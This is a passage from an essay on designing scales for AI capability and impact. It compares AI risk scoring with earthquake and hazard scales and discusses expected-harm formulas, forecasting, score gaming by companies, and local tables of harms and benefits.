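N is the number of attempts per year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the harm from each success. Suppose criminals make 10,000 attempts a year on small firms, 2 percent succeed, and each success costs $50,000. The expected harm is $10 million. If a new model doubles the attempts and raises the success rate to 3 percent, the expected harm rises by $20 million to $30 million. A further factor adjusts for access and is set at 1 for general public access. If only vetted customers can use the model and the factor is 0.1, the model adds $2 million.

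Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year. They calculate that to keep a model's added harm below $1 billion a year, a company would have to cut exposure to about 1.5 percent of its level under public access. This implies that public access would add roughly $67 billion of harm a year. A model too harmful to sell openly could therefore be acceptable for a small, vetted group.

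One objection is that these figures are guesses. Anterola and colleagues chose the success rates and access factors themselves, as illustrations, and found too little evidence to set a threshold for biological weapons. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop of 22 experts, reports no consensus on the best methods, although the European Union's code of practice asks companies to use "state of the art" ones. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) still lists modeling the path from capability to outcome as a task for researchers.

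Even a good relation between cause and effect can look more accurate than it is. USGS reports that PAGER, its earthquake alert system, issued 10,513 alerts between September 2010 and December 2025, and gives its accuracy as 95 percent, mainly in separating harmless earthquakes from serious ones. But 10,063 of the final alerts, about 96 percent, were green. A system that always answered "green" would have matched the final alerts just as often, so the other 450 are a better test of PAGER's accuracy.

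The best reply is that a company with a capability threshold already assumes some relation between capability and harm, and publishing that assumption lets others find its weak points. In the cyberattack model, the added harm from public access exceeds $1 billion whether the world's yearly losses are $100 billion or $1 trillion. But the verdict on vetted access changes with the assumptions, so auditors know to check how well the vetting works. Uncertainty also doesn't justify waiting when the delay does harm. Wald and colleagues argued in *Earthquake impact scale* that waiting for accurate loss figures after an earthquake could increase the losses.

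### Forecasting measured quantities

Levels may be unnecessary if forecasters can predict the quantities directly. A forecast can be scored only if somebody can observe the outcome. A number of deaths or work hours keeps information that is lost when it is converted to a level. Dollars and hours also have a true zero, so people can add and average them.

The expert survey LEAP includes many questions of this kind alongside its question about levels. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert in 2025 expected AI to assist with 18 percent of American work hours and use 7 percent of the country's electricity by 2030. The median expert also expected 15 percent of adults to use AI daily for companionship or emotional support, up from 6 percent.

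Measured quantities also have problems, because the measurements can be revised and counting favors what is easy to count. The panelists saw a starting figure of 2 percent for work hours. A later version of the underlying study gave a range of 1.6 to 6.6 percent, and Murphy and colleagues now use the midpoint, 4.1 percent. A forecast of 18 percent was therefore a ninefold increase from the figure the panelists saw, but about a fourfold increase from the revised one. Gomez and colleagues warn that thresholds suit deaths and property damage better than diffuse harms, and so affect which harms institutions notice.

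Still, researchers found the error in the starting figure and can correct for it, whereas nobody could show that AI's starting level on the Technological Richter Scale was wrong by a factor of two. Institutions can also count several things at once. Under European rules, banks judge the seriousness of a computer failure by how many clients it affects, how long it lasts, how many countries it reaches and what it costs. The same approach would work for AI, although people would first have to agree on how to count lost dignity or emotional dependence.

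### Where the earthquake comparison breaks

An earthquake begins at a known moment and place, whereas AI has no single starting time or epicenter. A model release comes closest, because it has a date, a developer and a set of test results. But developers update models, customers connect them to new tools, and rivals reproduce their abilities more cheaply, so the source keeps changing. AI also has no equivalent of distance, which is a major factor in predicting shaking. Access, price and adoption would have to take its place, as the access factor does in the cyberattack formula. The comparison therefore applies only to particular releases and doesn't support assigning a magnitude to AI as a whole.

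AI's effects can also be good. Rain is a better comparison here because the same 40 millimeters can save one farmer's crop and flood another's barn. A table of AI's effects can record both outcomes by giving each place separate grades for harm and benefit, which is a manageable change.

Gradual effects are harder to score. Gomez and colleagues use the term "standing conditions" for harms that continue at a low level across large populations, with no clear start or end. They cite an analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Claude, which found severe potential for disempowerment, roughly a loss of people's control over their own judgments and choices, in fewer than 1 in 1,000. The rate rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Event scales don't work for these harms because an alarm would either sound constantly or miss them entirely. Tracking the rate works better.

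Slow growth also undermines comparisons between models. Companies often judge a new model by the risk it adds to what already exists, and Ziosi and colleagues warn that total risk can rise unnoticed as this baseline shifts. Suppose a company accepts any model that adds less than 10 percent to the risk from its predecessor. Eight models in a row could each add 9 percent and pass, but together they would about double the risk. Seismologists avoid this problem by measuring every earthquake against the same reference. AI companies could likewise compare each model with a fixed point, such as the risk before any such model existed.

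The most serious difference is that the score can change what it measures. AI companies, unlike earthquakes, respond to their scores, and they have reasons to push them up or down. A high capability score attracts customers, so a company may train its models on tasks that resemble the test. A low score on a dangerous capability can spare the company from adding protections. In a simulated network attack that Anterola and colleagues discuss, results improved by up to 59 percent when the computing budget rose from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model processes). A company that wanted a low score could therefore stop the test early.

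Companies may also face pressure to weaken their thresholds. OpenAI's framework has two thresholds for cyberattacks, while Anthropic's February 2026 policy has none. Anterola and colleagues fear a race to the bottom, in which companies with strict thresholds are pushed to match weaker ones. California's SB 53 penalizes developers for failing to follow their own frameworks, not for missing a shared minimum, so it offers little protection against a framework that was lax from the start. Companies can also get around limits on risk by producing low estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest having separate assessors estimate each step of an attack, so that no single assessor determines the total.

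The public reacts as well. A high grade for AI's effects on translators could persuade students to avoid the profession, which would then shrink partly because of the grade. A warning about cyberattacks could lead firms to fix their software, preventing the losses and making the forecast look wrong. Warnings also change the effects of natural hazards, as when people leave the beach after a tsunami warning. But seismology has no parallel for a source that adapts to its own score. Independent testers, undisclosed tasks and fixed computing budgets can reduce this problem, but researchers would also have to keep refitting any relation between scores and effects.

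### Matching the score to the decision

These arguments favor different scores for different decisions.

| Decision | Most useful score | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Setting a safety threshold before release | Capability, with the threshold based on acceptable harm | Harms that depend on how people use the model, and old abilities that become cheap |
| Resolving a forecast | A measured quantity from a named source | Changes that nobody counts |
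| Directing aid | Felt effects in each occupation or region | Harm that no payment can repair, and people missing from the records |
| Informing the public | Local effects, with a plain warning of what may come | Detail that specialists need to compare models |

As a safety threshold, Anterola and colleagues propose that a company should strengthen its safeguards once a model completes all 32 steps of the simulated network attack. To avoid acting on a single lucky run, they require the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero. No model released before 2026 had completed all the steps. In 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 trials and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 6 of 10.

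That safeguard does not work. With the method they name, the lower end is above zero whenever a model succeeds even once, and for 1 success in 10 it is about 0.25 percent. Requiring a lower end above 5 percent would be a meaningful test, which Mythos Preview would pass at about 26 percent and GPT-5.5 would fail at about 3 percent.

Even with a good test, companies could rate the same model differently. A model could reach OpenAI's "High" level for cyberattacks, which depends on what the model can do, without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold, which depends on expected harm.

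Forecasters should ask about capability and effects separately, because they are not equally hard to predict. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a 2021 essay by Daniel Kokotajlo about what 2026 would look like. They call his predictions about the technology "eerily accurate", but his predictions about its social effects were mostly wrong even in direction, as he conceded. They also note that AI-related psychosis surprised most observers, while widely predicted AI manipulation of elections had not happened when they wrote.

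Aid decisions require local figures, because a broad average can miss a badly affected group. According to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026), the unemployment bill would extend benefits only if the jobless rate jumps. Suppose an occupation with a million workers loses half its jobs and nobody finds another. In a labor force of about 170 million, the national rate would rise by only 0.3 percentage points. If the trigger used a national rate, those workers would probably get no extra weeks. Litan's *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* (2026) details and costs a different way to protect workers from AI disruption. Any such plan has to identify the affected workers, which a capability score can't do.

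The public mostly needs to know what is likely to happen nearby and what to do about it. A benchmark score is a poor guide to either because, as Narayanan points out about the bar exam, passing a test isn't the same as doing the job. But a report that covers only effects people have already felt would leave out dangers that have not yet caused harm. One sentence on what the latest models can do, and who could misuse them, would fill much of that gap.

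### An illustration

In an invented case, a company finishes a model in January. In testing, it scores 178 on Epoch AI's capability index and completes the simulated network attack in 4 of 10 trials. The company starts selling it to the public in February. Over the next year, criminals use the model to steal $300 million, and customers save time worth $4 billion.

On the severity scale that Saeri and colleagues used, financial losses between $100 million and $10 billion are level 4, "severe", so the worldwide impact is level 4. The table shows what happened in four places.

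| Place and group | Harm | Benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Freelance translators in Portugal | Income down 35% | Faster drafts for those who keep clients |
| Town councils in Ohio with old software | Two lose access to their records for a week | None |
| Accountants in Toronto | Fewer openings for beginners | Monthly accounts take two days instead of five |
| Clinics in rural Nigeria without access to the model | None | None |

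The capability score is the same in all four rows. The next table shows how much each rating would help with four questions.

| Question | Capability score | Worldwide level | Local table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the company need stronger protections before February? | Yes | Not available yet | Not available yet |
| Did thefts exceed $250 million? | No answer | No clear answer, since level 4 starts at $100 million | No answer without figures for every place |
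| Who needs help? | No answer | No answer | Translators in Portugal and councils in Ohio |
| What should a student in Toronto know? | Little of use | "Severe" harm somewhere | Fewer first jobs in accounting |

None of the three ratings settles the question about thefts. The worldwide level would be 4 whether criminals stole $300 million or $9 billion, so a forecaster would need the dollar figure itself, from a source named in advance. A net score would look excellent, at $3.7 billion in gains, although the translators received hardly any of that money.

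If the company had sold the model only to 50 vetted security firms, its capability score would still be 178, and it would still have completed 4 of the 10 attacks. The thefts would probably have been far smaller, and most of the local table would be empty. A regulator could not tell the two releases apart from the capability score alone, and might conclude from the effects alone that the restricted model was weak.

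### Rules for building a scale

Revisions to older scales suggest some practical rules. Designers should name the quantity they are measuring and choose one that keeps rising as the thing itself grows, as seismologists did when they moved to seismic moment. When an AI test saturates, designers should run the same models on the old and new versions so that scores from the two can be compared. They should also fix and publish the scale's zero point and the test conditions, including the computing budget.

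Cause and effect should be recorded separately. Climate researchers had trouble with an eruption index because it measured ash and people used it to answer questions about cooling. Similarly, a capability index that included job losses could not show whether capability leads to job losses. Near misses also need their own grade.

The description of each grade of effect should include numbers and local conditions, as the European earthquake scale does for buildings. "More than 20 percent of translators who worked full time last year now work less than half time" is much less open to argument than "Many translators lost work." The designers would also have to record how exposed the translators were, for example whether they worked on instruction manuals or novels, before comparing countries.

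Every level should specify who needs to act and how, which was a central aim of the Torino Scale's new wording. It should also state whether the rating will probably change. A level meant for a company's security staff should not sound like an instruction to the public, because reporters will find it.

Finally, someone has to keep the original observations so that others can regrade them when the scale changes. For AI, that means storing test transcripts, incident reports and payroll records with the scores, and labeling each score with the version of the scale used.
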